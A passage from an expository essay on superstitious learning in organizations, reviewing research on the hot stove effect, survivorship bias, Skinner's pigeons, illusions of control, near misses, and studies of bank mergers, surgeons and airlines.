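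A more recent simulation, *Rapid Learning and Adaptive Search in Complex Environments*, found conditions in which fast learners do better. These learners are managers who underestimate the noise in their feedback and so revise their beliefs too strongly. Early on, they often adopt options that are worse than they look. But they also try more options and correct many of these mistakes by experimenting further. As they find exceptionally good options and sample them repeatedly, their beliefs improve. In the more complex environments, they outperform even managers who judge the noise correctly and update by the rules of probability. Cautious learners do well only in simpler environments, where small differences between options matter.

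The two sets of results are compatible because the learners have different options to choose from. A firm choosing between two suppliers has little to discover, and its main danger is misranking them, while a firm with thousands of possible product designs may never see the best one if it waits to be sure of each. *Cautious Exploitation* also distinguishes how fast an organization updates its beliefs from how strongly it favors the option it currently believes is best. An organization can update its beliefs slowly and still strongly favor its current best option. The advice for a particular company depends on how complex its environment is, which none of these simulations can establish.

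### Options abandoned too early

The company in the supplier example kept buying from both suppliers. In practice, it would probably drop one that started badly, and then it would receive no more deliveries that could change its assessment of that supplier.

An organization that repeats what has gone well and avoids what has gone badly will discover when it has overrated an option, because it keeps using it, but not when it has underrated one, because it stays away from it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well. They showed that it puts new options at a disadvantage, as well as risky ones, which are more likely to start with a very bad result. An organization may therefore look timid or set in its ways even though nobody in it dislikes risk or change.

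Avoidance need not be complete to produce a false lesson. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, works through a case in which a bad start only leads to a smaller sample. His numbers fit an example the paper mentions, a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university it thinks less of. Suppose the university's graduates are on average as good as the firm's usual recruits, which is a score of 0, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. The firm hires two graduates. If their average score is above 0, it hires ten more; otherwise, it hires one more. It then averages all the scores it has seen.

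The firm's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and falls below zero 58.7 percent of the time. If the first two graduates average +1, the firm makes ten more hires, who will average about 0, so the overall average falls to about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, the firm makes only one more hire, which raises the average to about −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later hires dilute the good ones much more. The bias shrinks as the samples grow and is larger when individual results vary more. It is −0.705 when the standard deviation is 5.

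The firm in this example computes its averages correctly, but it doesn't trust small samples less than large ones. Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, who starts with a reasonable estimate and revises it by the rules of probability, taking the sample size into account. Averaged over many such learners, the bias disappears. But if scores and starting estimates follow bell curves, and better early results lead to larger samples, more than half of the learners still underestimate the true average of the options they are learning about. A smaller number overestimate it by enough to balance them out.

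The theorem also implies that an organization that takes a larger sample after a bad start will tend to be too optimistic. If the firm instead ran ten more trials after two poor results and only one more after two good ones, its expected error would be +0.141. A laboratory that investigates every alarming test at length but approves reassuring ones after a quick check would make this error, even if it recorded every result honestly.

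Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the hot stove effect, because the organization is more willing to retry a risky or new option. But the organization also stays longer with options that really are bad.

Other people's experience can help with fewer drawbacks. Park and Puranam modeled two managers who hire from the same set of candidate types but start with different beliefs. On her own, each manager updates her beliefs only about the types she hires. In one version, each manager also sees whom the other hired and how those hires performed. In another, the managers tell each other what they believe. Both forms of exchange helped even when neither manager knew more than the other at the start, because each manager supplied information about choices the other had not made.

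A drawback of sharing beliefs was that it made the managers' choices more alike, so together they tried fewer types. Seeing actions and results worked better than sharing beliefs when there were few types to choose from, the differences between them were large, and time was not short. For a company with several teams, this suggests that a shared file of raw results may sometimes be more useful than a meeting where the teams agree on what they have learned.

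The hot stove model does not establish that people's caution comes from the process it describes. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of the research, cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin of chief executives and finance chiefs. Those who had previously worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. The model predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if those managers had learned a correct lesson about debt that their luckier peers had missed.

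### Samples without failures

An organization that studies other companies may miss the failures, because bankrupt companies aren't around to visit and business books are mostly about successful ones. In the 2003 paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell showed that this can make risky practices look effective when they are unrelated to performance.

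Studying only the firms that survive can make a risky strategy look better than it is. In a hypothetical industry, 100 cautious firms spread their money over many projects, and each earns 5 percent a year. Another 100 firms each put everything into one project. Half of them earn 20 percent and half lose 10 percent, so their average return is also 5 percent. The firms that lose money close. A consultant who later studies the industry finds only the 150 remaining firms, and the 50 bold ones earn four times as much as the 100 cautious ones. She advises her clients to concentrate on one project. Her figures are accurate, but clients who followed her advice would get the same average return as the cautious firms and have an even chance of going out of business.

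According to the 2003 paper, the bias also favors unreliable and uninformed practices over reliable and informed ones, because they produce more extreme results and observers see mainly the successes. The consultant could correct this bias by starting with every firm that existed when they chose their strategies. Her 200 firms would then show no difference in average returns. However, such data is hard to collect, particularly in a young industry where failed firms left few records.

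More reports from existing firms would not help, since they would all have the same gap. They may not add much information either. Levitt and March warn that organizations overestimate how much experience supports a lesson when the cases they combine are not independent. Part of what an organization learns from others is likely to be information it once gave them.

Similarly, people within a single organization settle into the work they are good at and therefore fail less and less often, as Levinthal and March (1993) point out in *The Myopia of Learning*. Their record is accurate for that work, but if they use it to judge their chances at something new, they are likely to be far too confident.

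### Changing fewer things at once

Most of the examples so far involve a single learner in a world that doesn't change. Lounamaa and March (1987), in *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team*, modeled a team in which everyone learns at the same time. Two members revise their beliefs about each other from experience, while a coordinator adjusts how the team coordinates. Learning was a powerful way to improve the team's performance, but members could confound it by misreading a result or misjudging whose behavior had caused it. Simultaneous learning could also confound it, because each person was learning about a situation that the others were changing.

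Lounamaa and March suggested that such a team could often do better by learning more slowly, making fewer changes at once and adjusting the size of its changes. The chatbot company can illustrate why each might help. Suppose monthly complaints about flattery vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 per 100,000 conversations, and the company makes a change that lowers the average by 1. If it compares one month before the change with one month after, complaints will appear to have risen 36 percent of the time. A company that tries something new every month and keeps only what seems to work will therefore discard more than a third of such improvements and keep half of the changes that do nothing, which results in the random drift that Levitt and March warned of.

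Comparing six months before the change with six months after it lowers the chance of a misleading result to 19 percent. A larger change helps even more, since one that lowers complaints by 4 would mislead the company only 8 percent of the time after a single month. Levitt and March therefore recommend large changes over small ones when the aim is to learn what works, though a large change that proves wrong will also do more harm.

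When a company makes two changes at once, waiting for more data about the combination will not separate their effects. If new reward weights lower complaints by 3 and new grading instructions introduced the same day raise them by 2, even a perfect measurement will show only a fall of 1. The company will probably keep both changes and never learn that one of them is making things worse. This is the main argument for changing one thing at a time.

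The argument is weaker if the company can give different users different versions, because the obstacle to learning is making changes together for everyone. The company could release all four combinations of old and new weights and instructions at once, each to a random group of users, and see what each change does alone and whether the two interact.

Where an organization cannot run such a comparison, Levinthal and March suggest keeping one part unchanged so that another can learn. Dividing a company into departments partly does this, because marketing and production can each test their own ideas and judge the results as if the other did not exist. This works as long as the departments have little effect on each other, but when they interact, each may improve its own figures at the other's expense.

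Separation can also hide problems. Levinthal and March observe that tightly connected organizations are good at detecting errors, because a fault in one place soon causes trouble elsewhere, but poor at diagnosing them. In loosely connected organizations, the cause of an error is easier to find, but people outside the department may never hear about the error. They think the right balance depends on how frequent errors are and how hard they are to diagnose. For example, a factory with a large stock of half-finished parts can keep running while its managers study a failed machine, but they may not learn of the failure unless someone tells them.

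## Laboratory experiments on learning from uncontrolled outcomes

In the model, the hotel chain that always succeeded became committed to one routine because the learning rule strengthened whatever it had just done. Psychologists test whether people and animals do the same by giving them rewards regardless of what they do. Because the experimenters know that the action has no effect on the rewards, they can tell that any belief in its effect is false.

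### Skinner's pigeons

In the classic experiment, described in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner put each of eight hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. When food came every 15 seconds, six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

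Skinner explained the habits by reinforcement, in which a reward makes the behavior before it more frequent. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, so it is more likely to be turning the next time food arrives. Long gaps between meals weaken the effect because the bird does more things that aren't followed by food. Skinner found that a one-minute gap was much less effective than a 15-second gap at starting a habit, but an established habit could survive longer gaps. One bird that received food once a minute began hopping from side to side. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped hopping.

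He called this "a sort of superstition" and compared it to card players' rituals for changing their luck. But Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that his evidence was informal observation, apart from one mechanical record of the hopping bird.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons and recorded what each bird did in every second between meals. Food came every 12 seconds on one schedule and at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds on another. Soon after a meal, the birds turned, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor, and these activities rarely coincided with food. Later in the interval they began a different activity, which they usually continued until the food came. For all four birds, this activity eventually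 became pecking at the wall that held the hopper.

Their strongest evidence against Skinner is how the pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than doing anything else, and this was what they were most often doing when food arrived. On Skinner's account, the food should have strengthened that habit. Instead, the birds abruptly dropped it and began to peck. One bird made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it had not pecked in any earlier session.

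Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the time since the last meal had become a signal for food and set off pecking, just as food itself does. They admitted that this did not explain every case, partly because other laboratories had seen different habits persist. Later work mostly supports their doubts about Skinner. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe nine experiments by Timberlake and Lucas in which different pigeons behaved surprisingly alike. The birds stepped, bobbed their heads and pressed against the wall around the hopper, and they tended to do so even when being near the hopper in the last three seconds meant they got no food. Chickens on a similar schedule scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when they forage.

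Skinner stood by his observation. He wrote in *Upon Further Reflection*, in a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that he was "quite sure" of it and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. Koichi Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubted that studies like Staddon and Simmelhag's replicate the original, because they emphasize how birds behave once their habits have become stable. The objection has some merit, but Staddon and Simmelhag also recorded the early sessions, and the birds' switch from putting their heads in the hopper to pecking is hard to explain as accidental reinforcement.

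If they are right, the pigeons may have learned nothing false. They correctly learned when food was due and did what pigeons do when they expect food. The experiment is therefore weak support for the idea that chance rewards teach false lessons, though people often cite it for this. Experiments with people can give better evidence because the experimenter can ask participants what they believe.

### Students and levers

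Ono (1987), in *Superstitious behavior in humans*, tried a similar arrangement with 20 undergraduates. They had three large levers within reach, but Ono did not ask for any particular behavior. A counter added points, each accompanied by a red lamp and a short buzzer. For some students the points came at fixed intervals of 30 or 60 seconds, and for others at varying intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds. Three colored signals also appeared, with no consistent relation to the points or to anything the students did.

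Only three of the 20 students developed persistent superstitious behavior. With so few students, the true share could plausibly be from about 3 to 38 percent, but even 38 percent is well below the six out of eight pigeons that Skinner reported. The longer intervals may partly explain the difference, since Skinner had found that one-minute intervals worked poorly for pigeons.

Psychologists disagree about what such results show. Heltzer and Vyse count Ono's study among several that demonstrated superstitious conditioning in people, while Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude from it that such conditioning, if it occurs, is not very common. Three cases in 20 are compatible with both claims. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also warn that people who can talk make up rules for themselves. A student who pulls a lever twice before each point may be following such a rule rather than responding automatically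 to the reward.

That is much less of a problem for a theory of organizations than for a theory of conditioning, because people in organizations form theories and act on them. So a study by Aeschleman and colleagues, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez criticize on these grounds, is still useful here. It asked some participants to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Nothing they did affected either word. In one experiment the words appeared every six seconds or every six minutes, and in another every 15 seconds or never. Those trying to prevent "bad" who saw it only every six minutes or never were the most confident that they had found a way to control the word.

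They were in much the same position as the payments company with the useless fix. Their confidence suggests that a clean record persuades people even when it is weak evidence.

### Frequent success and the illusion of control

A larger body of research studies the illusion of control, the belief that one's own action produces an outcome it does not affect. Psychologists treat it as a special case of the illusion of causality, in which the supposed cause can be anything. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) describe the usual test in *Illusions of causality*. A participant plays a doctor and sees the records of 40 or 50 invented patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether they recovered. The participant then rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

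They give an example in which a pill makes no difference.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Did not take the pill | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The standard measure of the pill's effect is the recovery rate with it minus the recovery rate without it:

Δp = 80/(80 + 20) − 80/(80 + 20) = 0

The correct rating is therefore zero, but people often give a higher one, and their error is larger when the outcome they want is common. They see more influence when the outcome happens 75 percent of the time, with or without the supposed cause, than when it happens 25 percent of the time, although Δp is zero in both cases.

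In the best-known demonstration, Alloy and Abramson asked people how much control pressing a button gave them over a green light. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* reports that participants chose whether to press on each of 40 trials. When pressing made no difference, they still judged it more influential if the light came on often. Other researchers have found the same bias in many other tasks. *Causal illusions in the classroom* lists versions with ambiguous outcomes, versions with outcomes that the supposed cause made less likely, and one that showed people a single trial a day for 24 days. That last version is closer than most to managers' experience, because managers also have to remember results that arrive far apart.

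One likely reason is that people give too much weight to cases in which the action and the good outcome occur together. The table has 80 such cases. If only 20 percent of patients in each row had recovered, it would have 20, and the pill would be just as useless. Random variation cannot explain the bias, because for a given number of cases it is equally large whether the good outcome occurs 75 or 25 percent of the time.

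Taking the action more often also strengthens the illusion. Suppose 150 of 200 patients take the pill, and 80 percent recover whether or not they take it. Then 120 people both take the pill and recover. If only 50 take it, that number falls to 40. A doctor who gives the pill to all 200 will see 160 recoveries and have nothing to compare them with, because the table's second row is empty. Many companies create the same problem when they introduce a new procedure in every office on the same day.

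In the constant-success model, the hotel chain's managers had little experience with the routine they abandoned, so their false lesson came partly from missing information. The participants in the pill experiments saw patients from both rows, which gave them all the information they needed, but many still reached the wrong answer.

The illusion of control can also affect what people do next. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade and when others outperform us* reports two experiments in which people tried to light a bulb. How often it lit accounted for 14 percent of the variation in how much control they felt in the first experiment and 49 percent in the second. As rewards dwindled in the first experiment, people who had come to feel more in control kept going for longer. Such persistence might help an organization that is waiting for a good project to produce results,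 but the same belief could also lead it to continue a useless one.

### Near misses that count as successes

In the pill experiments, everyone could tell whether a patient had recovered. After a near miss, people must first decide whether to count the outcome as a success or a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how students and NASA employees and contractors made this decision.

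In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss, when luck prevented failure, as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. If the manager made the same choices in each case, fair ratings would all be the same, because luck does not reflect skill. The participants seem to have judged the manager by how the mission ended.

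Levitt and March observe that organizations distinguish sharply between success and failure, which helps explain this. If the target is for the mission to survive, a near miss counts as a success. Dillon and Tinsley argue that when an organization does not hold managers accountable for near misses, both the organization and the managers give up a chance to learn.

Their second set of studies compared the choices of people who had near-miss information with the choices of people who did not. In one experiment, described in the online supplement, both groups read the same data about failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose a riskier alternative more readily because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

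A simple calculation shows what they may have missed. A plant manager thinks a safety valve sticks in either 5 percent or 20 percent of production runs, and considers the two rates equally likely. During one run the valve sticks, but the pressure happens to be low and nothing explodes. A stuck valve is four times as likely at the higher rate, so she should raise her estimate of the chance that the higher rate is correct from 50 percent to 80 percent. If she instead records the run as a success and treats it like any run in which the valve worked, she will lower that estimate to 46 percent.

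However, feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. The run also showed that a stuck valve doesn't always cause an explosion, which would reassure a manager who had assumed that it did. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were revising probabilities in this way. They concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, and speculated that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If so, a company that asks its managers only for probability estimates may not notice that they have become more willing to take risks.

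A near miss can make people complacent or prompt them to act. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when each happens, using situations such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions. The lesson they drew therefore depended on how they interpreted the event as well as on what happened. Researchers can use airlines' records of near misses to check whether organizations with trained staff and formal reporting make the same mistake.

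### From one learner to an organization

Experiments on people support the psychological part of superstitious learning fairly well. People can credit an action for a good result that followed it, even when the evidence against that belief is in front of them. This illusion does not require vanity, since *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* notes that people also form such illusions when they merely watch someone else take a fake medicine and report feeling better. A company that asks an uninvolved department to review a project will therefore remove vanity as a motive for error, but not the illusion itself.

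An organization has some advantages over a student in an experiment, because it can tabulate its results, calculate Δp, and hire people who know why the second row matters. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* suggests that training also helps somewhat. But if an organization rewards managers for near misses as if they were successes, it may promote those who take the most risks and have been lucky so far. A single participant's rating cannot have that effect, and these experiments do not measure how often it happens in companies.

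These experiments provide hardly any evidence about role-constrained or audience learning. There was no organization between the person and the outcome, so these two of the four links in the learning cycle could not fail. Ono's students could pull any lever they liked, and the person deciding whether to press a button did not need a committee's approval. Nobody had to persuade a superior who preferred a different explanation or compete with a rival for the credit.

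Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, studied superstition and social learning by replacing participants during the experiment. This design resembles staff turnover and can test whether a false lesson outlasts the people who first drew it. To test audience learning, one participant would need to see the evidence and another to make the decision. The experimenter could then give the second participant a deadline or a competing goal and measure how often good advice from the first changes the decision.

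## Statistical studies of companies, surgeons and airlines

A participant in one of those experiments knew within seconds whether the light had come on, and the experimenter knew that the button did nothing. A bank that buys another bank waits years to see how the purchase turns out, and nobody knows how the buyer would have done without it. Researchers who study real organizations have to infer learning from records, usually by checking whether results improve with experience. False lessons are harder to find this way, because the researcher also needs to know what people believed.

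### Overconfidence in bank mergers

Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, used data on both beliefs and results to look for confidence that exceeded competence among American banks that bought other banks. An acquired bank no longer has separate accounts once the buyer has absorbed it, so managers have trouble telling how the deal went. Zollo argued that they may then judge their skill by the number of deals they have done.

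Zollo's example is Banc One, which had much practice at moving acquired banks onto its own computer systems. It followed its usual routines with a Colorado bank that was already changing systems. Banc One tried to complete both changes at once, and a long period of instability followed. He contrasts this with the chipmaker Intel, whose managers aren't sure why their factories work so well. When they build a new one, they copy the old ones down to the color of the walls.

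In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest American bank holding companies. Of these, 164 had made acquisitions since 1985 and remained independent, and 51 of them replied. He dropped incomplete replies and banks with fewer than five acquisitions, which left 29 banks and 167 deals from 1986 to 1995.

One manager at each bank, usually the head of acquisitions or the person in charge of integrating acquired banks, rated its past deals from −2 ("many problems") to 2 ("great"). Zollo measured perceived past success as the share of a bank's earlier deals rated 1 or 2. He measured actual performance as the buyer's stock return over the three years after a deal, minus the return on a portfolio of companies similar in size and in ratio of market value to book value.

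The managers' ratings were almost unrelated to these returns, with a correlation of 0.06. This suggests that managers could not tell good deals from bad ones, but the share price is an imperfect measure because it reflects everything a bank does over three years. Zollo accepts that a small acquisition may hardly affect it.

In his weaker test, banks that thought well of their past deals did worse in the next one. When perceived past success was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between 48 and 86 percent of deals rated successful, the next deal's three-year return was about 21 percentage points lower. This estimate controls for the quality of the acquired bank, the size of both banks, whether they served the same area and how fully the buyer integrated its purchase.

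Zollo gave two other possible explanations for this result. A bank unhappy with its past deals may search harder for a better way to do the next one, as firms do in Cyert and March's theory. Results may also return to average after a lucky run.

The second explanation, luck, could explain why a bank with a good merger record does worse than it did before, but not why it does worse than a bank with a poor record. If all banks were equally good at mergers and their records differed only by luck, both banks could expect an average result next time.

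The stronger test of the objection is whether the relation becomes more negative with experience. A return to average gives no reason to expect this, because luck matters less in a record of twenty deals than in a record of five, so a longer record should be a better guide to the next result. If experience mainly builds competence, managers should also become better judges of their own performance. Zollo found that the relation became more negative as banks did more deals, as he would expect if experience added to confidence faster than to competence.

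His full model shows how much this depends on the bank. When perceived past success is one standard deviation higher, the expected change in the next deal's return, in percentage points, is

−14 − 18E + 19C + 14V

E is the number of earlier acquisitions, C is the number of written tools the bank has for managing acquisitions, and V is how varied the earlier acquisitions were. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average, so E = 1 means about 21 earlier acquisitions, compared with an average of 11.

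| Type of bank | Change in the next deal's three-year return |
|---|---|
| Average on all three measures | −14 points |
| More experience (E = 1) | −32 points |
| More written tools (C = 1) | +5 points |
| More experience and more written tools | −13 points |
| More experience, tools and variety | +1 point |

The final article, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (2009), reports effects in the same directions for perceived success, experience, written lessons and variety. Todesco's *And Now, Marchionne, Don't Yield to Superstition*, an account of the article from Bocconi University, gives the same number of deals and adds that the problem was more severe in large companies. The effect sizes given here come from the 2005 version.

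The evidence has some weaknesses. Managers gave their ratings in 1996, after they knew how later deals had gone. A manager whose bank had just had a bad merger might remember earlier ones too favorably, which would also produce a negative relation. Zollo inferred confidence from ratings of past deals rather than asking managers how good they thought they were at acquisitions. And a bank that made several purchases within three years would have much the same stock returns after each, so the 167 deals are not fully independent observations. However, Zollo found that allowing for differences among the most frequent buyers changed the results little.

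Other research on mergers is mixed. Zollo cites a 1999 study by Haleblian and Finkelstein that found a U-shaped relation, in which results first got worse with experience and then improved. They thought buyers began by applying old lessons to deals that only looked similar, and later learned to tell the difference. *Do Acquirers Really Learn from Their Acquisition Experience*, a study of British buyers, found signs of learning after a failed first deal, while buyers who succeeded the first time were more likely to lose on the second. Comparing only two deals is more open to the objection about luck, because lucky winners and unlucky losers would both tend to move back towards the average on the second deal.

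In *Learning by Observing*, DeLong and DeYoung (2004) explain the disappointing record of bank mergers differently. They argue that large bank acquisitions were new until recently, so managers had no history of good practice to draw on. If so, some banks may have had too few lessons rather than false ones.

### Written lessons and varied experience

Written lessons and varied experience both reduced the problem in Zollo's data. He counted the checklists, manuals and models each bank had developed for acquisitions, such as a guide to converting computer systems or a model for deciding how many staff a branch needs. Writing a manual makes managers spell out their reasoning and uncover assumptions they had not noticed. They also have to share what each of them saw, including mistakes, which may reduce their confidence as well as improve their knowledge.

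Zollo concluded that banks one standard deviation above average in written tools did not have the problem. By his figures, this is true of a bank with average experience, but a bank that is also one standard deviation above average in experience still has most of the problem. Such banks were probably common, because experienced banks tended to have more tools.

Zollo measured variety by comparing how profitable the acquired banks had been before the purchase. A buyer may want to keep the methods of a profitable bank and replace those of a failing one, so a manager who has bought both kinds has a reason to doubt that one procedure suits every deal. But Zollo expected variety to help least when results are easy to measure and causes are fairly clear, because then it may only make good methods harder to identify.

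Zollo did not assign manuals to banks at random, and the banks that wrote them may have been better managed in other ways. He also counted the tools without measuring whether they were right. In the flattery example, the chatbot company wrote its 90–10 weighting into its standard instructions both when the lesson was sound and when it was superstitious.

### Where experience does help

In bank mergers, Zollo found no reliable benefit from the number of earlier mergers alone. In aircraft production, by contrast, the eleventh airframe takes less than half as much labor as the first if labor costs fall at the rate in the earlier example.

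The rate of improvement varies so much that a company cannot count on a learning curve, even in manufacturing. Levitt and March add that some of the gain may come from customers who use the product and report back. Some companies set their prices expecting their costs to fall along such a curve. A number succeeded, but others failed because they misjudged how far experience spreads between firms. For example, a company that sells below cost to gain experience first may find that its rivals learn from the same experience.

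Rocket launches are a harder case because they are expensive, complicated and much less repetitive than building airframes. In *Failing to Learn* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai separated the effects of past successes and past failures in the orbital launch industry. They found that organizations learned more from failures, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. A news release from Desai's university, the University of Colorado Denver, points out that launch failures are high profile and hard to conceal (*Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

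Denrell's problem of missing failures may also arise here if launch companies that could not fix their rockets went out of business, leaving mostly those that could.

### Signs of learning in random data

A more serious difficulty is that a common statistical method finds learning from failure even where there is none. The method predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested it on simulated data in which every attempt had a 1 percent chance of failing, regardless of earlier results.

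In one set of 1,000 attempts, each earlier failure seemed to reduce the chance of another by about 3 percentage points. To see why, suppose a launch company fails on its fifth and twelfth launches. The fifth has the most earlier successes of any launch with no earlier failures, and the twelfth has the most of any launch with exactly one. When the method compares launches with the same number of earlier failures, more successes therefore always seem to lead to failure. Because the company isn't getting worse over time, a negative estimate for earlier failures has to offset this, which makes it look as though each failure taught the company something.

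The running totals also carry every past success and failure forward, so chance results pass the usual significance tests far more often than they should.

The same paper then used records of 111,719 liver transplants in the United States, counting a death within about a day as a failure. It applied the old method to the 41,704 transplants at centers that had opened in 1989 or later. Each past death seemed to lower the risk to later patients by 0.17 percentage points. In random data with the same overall death rate, the figure was 0.35 points. A researcher who saw only the real data would have reported highly significant learning, although the effect was about half as large as in data with no learning.

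A safer method is to look only at recent failures. After a transplant patient died within a day, the risk of such a death in the same center's next transplant was about 0.8 percentage points higher, compared with an overall rate of about 1.1 percent. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants were generally unrelated to the current result. The paper concludes that these data contain little evidence of learning from failure.

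That conclusion is probably fair for quick learning. A center that took a year to revise its procedures could improve a great deal without showing it in the next ten operations. A temporary problem, such as an exhausted team, might also raise the risk for two patients in a row and hide anything learned from the first death.

The paper lists the launch study among those that used versions of the older method, but says that these studies' extra controls may have reduced the method's faults. It does not claim to refute any of them. Still, the method tends to produce the result "failures teach more than successes" by accident, so the launch study supports that claim less strongly than the study's wide use in management writing suggests.

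### Whose failures teach

The results for heart surgeons point the other way. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 operations over ten years. The operations used a new, less invasive technique, and the records began close to its introduction, so they covered most of the surgeons' experience with it. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died.

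Surgeons' improvement was more closely related to their own past successes than to their own past failures. However, the failures of colleagues at the same hospital helped them more than those colleagues' successes did. The flaw in the older method makes a person's own failures look instructive, so it cannot easily explain why these surgeons appeared to learn more from their own successes.

KC and colleagues attribute the difference to how people explain results. Surgeons may put their own successes down to skill and their own failures down to circumstances, such as how ill the patient was. When a colleague's patient dies, they are more likely to look for a specific mistake, which they can then avoid. The operating records show deaths and survivals but not how surgeons explained them, so the results are consistent with this account but do not test it directly.

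The surgeons' difficulty in learning from their own failures eased as they accumulated successes and as their colleagues accumulated failures. Perhaps a surgeon with many successes finds it easier to admit a mistake, while colleagues' failures make it harder to blame bad luck. A hospital that reviews a death only with the surgeon who operated may miss much of what there is to learn.

What people learn also depends on how varied the failures are. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning From Complexity*, studied accidents and less serious incidents at American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose past errors had more varied causes later had lower accident rates. If an airline's last four accidents all seem to involve pilot error, it can "blame the pilot", as Haunschild and Sullivan put it, and stop there. If the causes were a pilot's mistake, a worn part, a loading error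 and bad weather, no single explanation covers them all and the airline has to look further. Specialist airlines gained this benefit, while those with more complex operations improved through other airlines' experience and general advances in technology.

This fits Zollo's finding on varied mergers and has a similar weakness. Investigators who look harder are likely to find more kinds of causes, so careful investigation could explain both the variety in the records and the later safety.

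What airlines learn from near misses also depends on what people notice. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley reported in 2016 that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people often treat a near miss as a success, and suggests that trained staff and formal reporting do not remove this tendency. *Don't sweat the small stuff* (Madsen, Tinsley and Dillon-Merrill, 2021) discusses learning from near misses under the heading of superstitious learning.

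### Why some settings teach better

Learning seems to be easiest where people can count the outcome, see it often and find out what caused it. An aircraft factory records the labor hours spent on every airframe. A surgeon knows whether a patient lived or died, although the reason may be disputed. Managers may still disagree three years after a merger about whether it succeeded.

*Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* explains why infrequent events are especially hard to learn from. People see so many peculiarities and so much outside interference in each case that they find little to apply across the organization. A bank's managers, for example, can always find something unusual about a merger that went badly. Uncertainty also encourages wishful thinking and leads people to rely on what they already believed.

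Having many cases does not guarantee quick learning, however. Liver transplants are common and deaths are easy to count, yet the transplant records showed no quick improvement after a death. Launch failures are much rarer but receive far more attention. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a special commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. If the launch findings are right, an investigation on that scale may make up for a small number of cases, but a company can't afford one for every failure.

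These studies can be compared only roughly, since they cover different industries and measure different things. The same noise that makes it hard for managers to tell whether a merger worked also makes it hard for researchers to tell whether managers learned. Aircraft factories may therefore appear to learn better than banks partly because their learning is easier to measure. But noise alone would tend to hide a relation, and Zollo found a clear negative one that grew with experience.

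Even a countable outcome can mislead if people choose what to report. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organizations deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but estimated that 70 to 90 percent were met with blame, and Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported. Crashes and deaths are much harder to leave out of the record than other incidents, but an airline that punishes pilots for reporting incidents may see its incident rate fall while its flights become no safer.

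### Why the broken link stays hidden

A hospital's death rate for one operation could stay at 2 percent for five years under several kinds of incomplete learning, which could not be told apart from the death rate alone. A surgeon may have found a safer technique that hospital rules forbid (role-constrained learning). She may have tested it and sent the results to a committee that ignored them (audience learning). The hospital may have adopted a useless checklist and credited it with one good year, or its surgeons may disagree about why patients die.

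The cause of an improvement is also hard to identify. If a hospital's surgical death rate falls, the hospital may have learned from its failures, bought better equipment that every hospital now uses, or stopped employing its worst surgeon. A researcher can adjust for some of these causes, but cannot tell from the falling death rate whether the surgeons' explanation for it is correct.

Zollo came closest to finding where the learning cycle broke because he compared managers' views of past deals with the results of later ones. His results are consistent with managers misinterpreting their experience, but he did not observe which lessons they took from one merger to the next. An integration manager at one of the 29 banks may have known that the usual procedure would fail but lacked the authority to change it. The bank would have had the same poor return, and the survey would have recorded only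 that someone there rated the earlier deals a success. To detect such a case, a researcher would need memos, minutes and interviews that show who knew what before the deal closed.

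## Case studies of lessons that did not reach action

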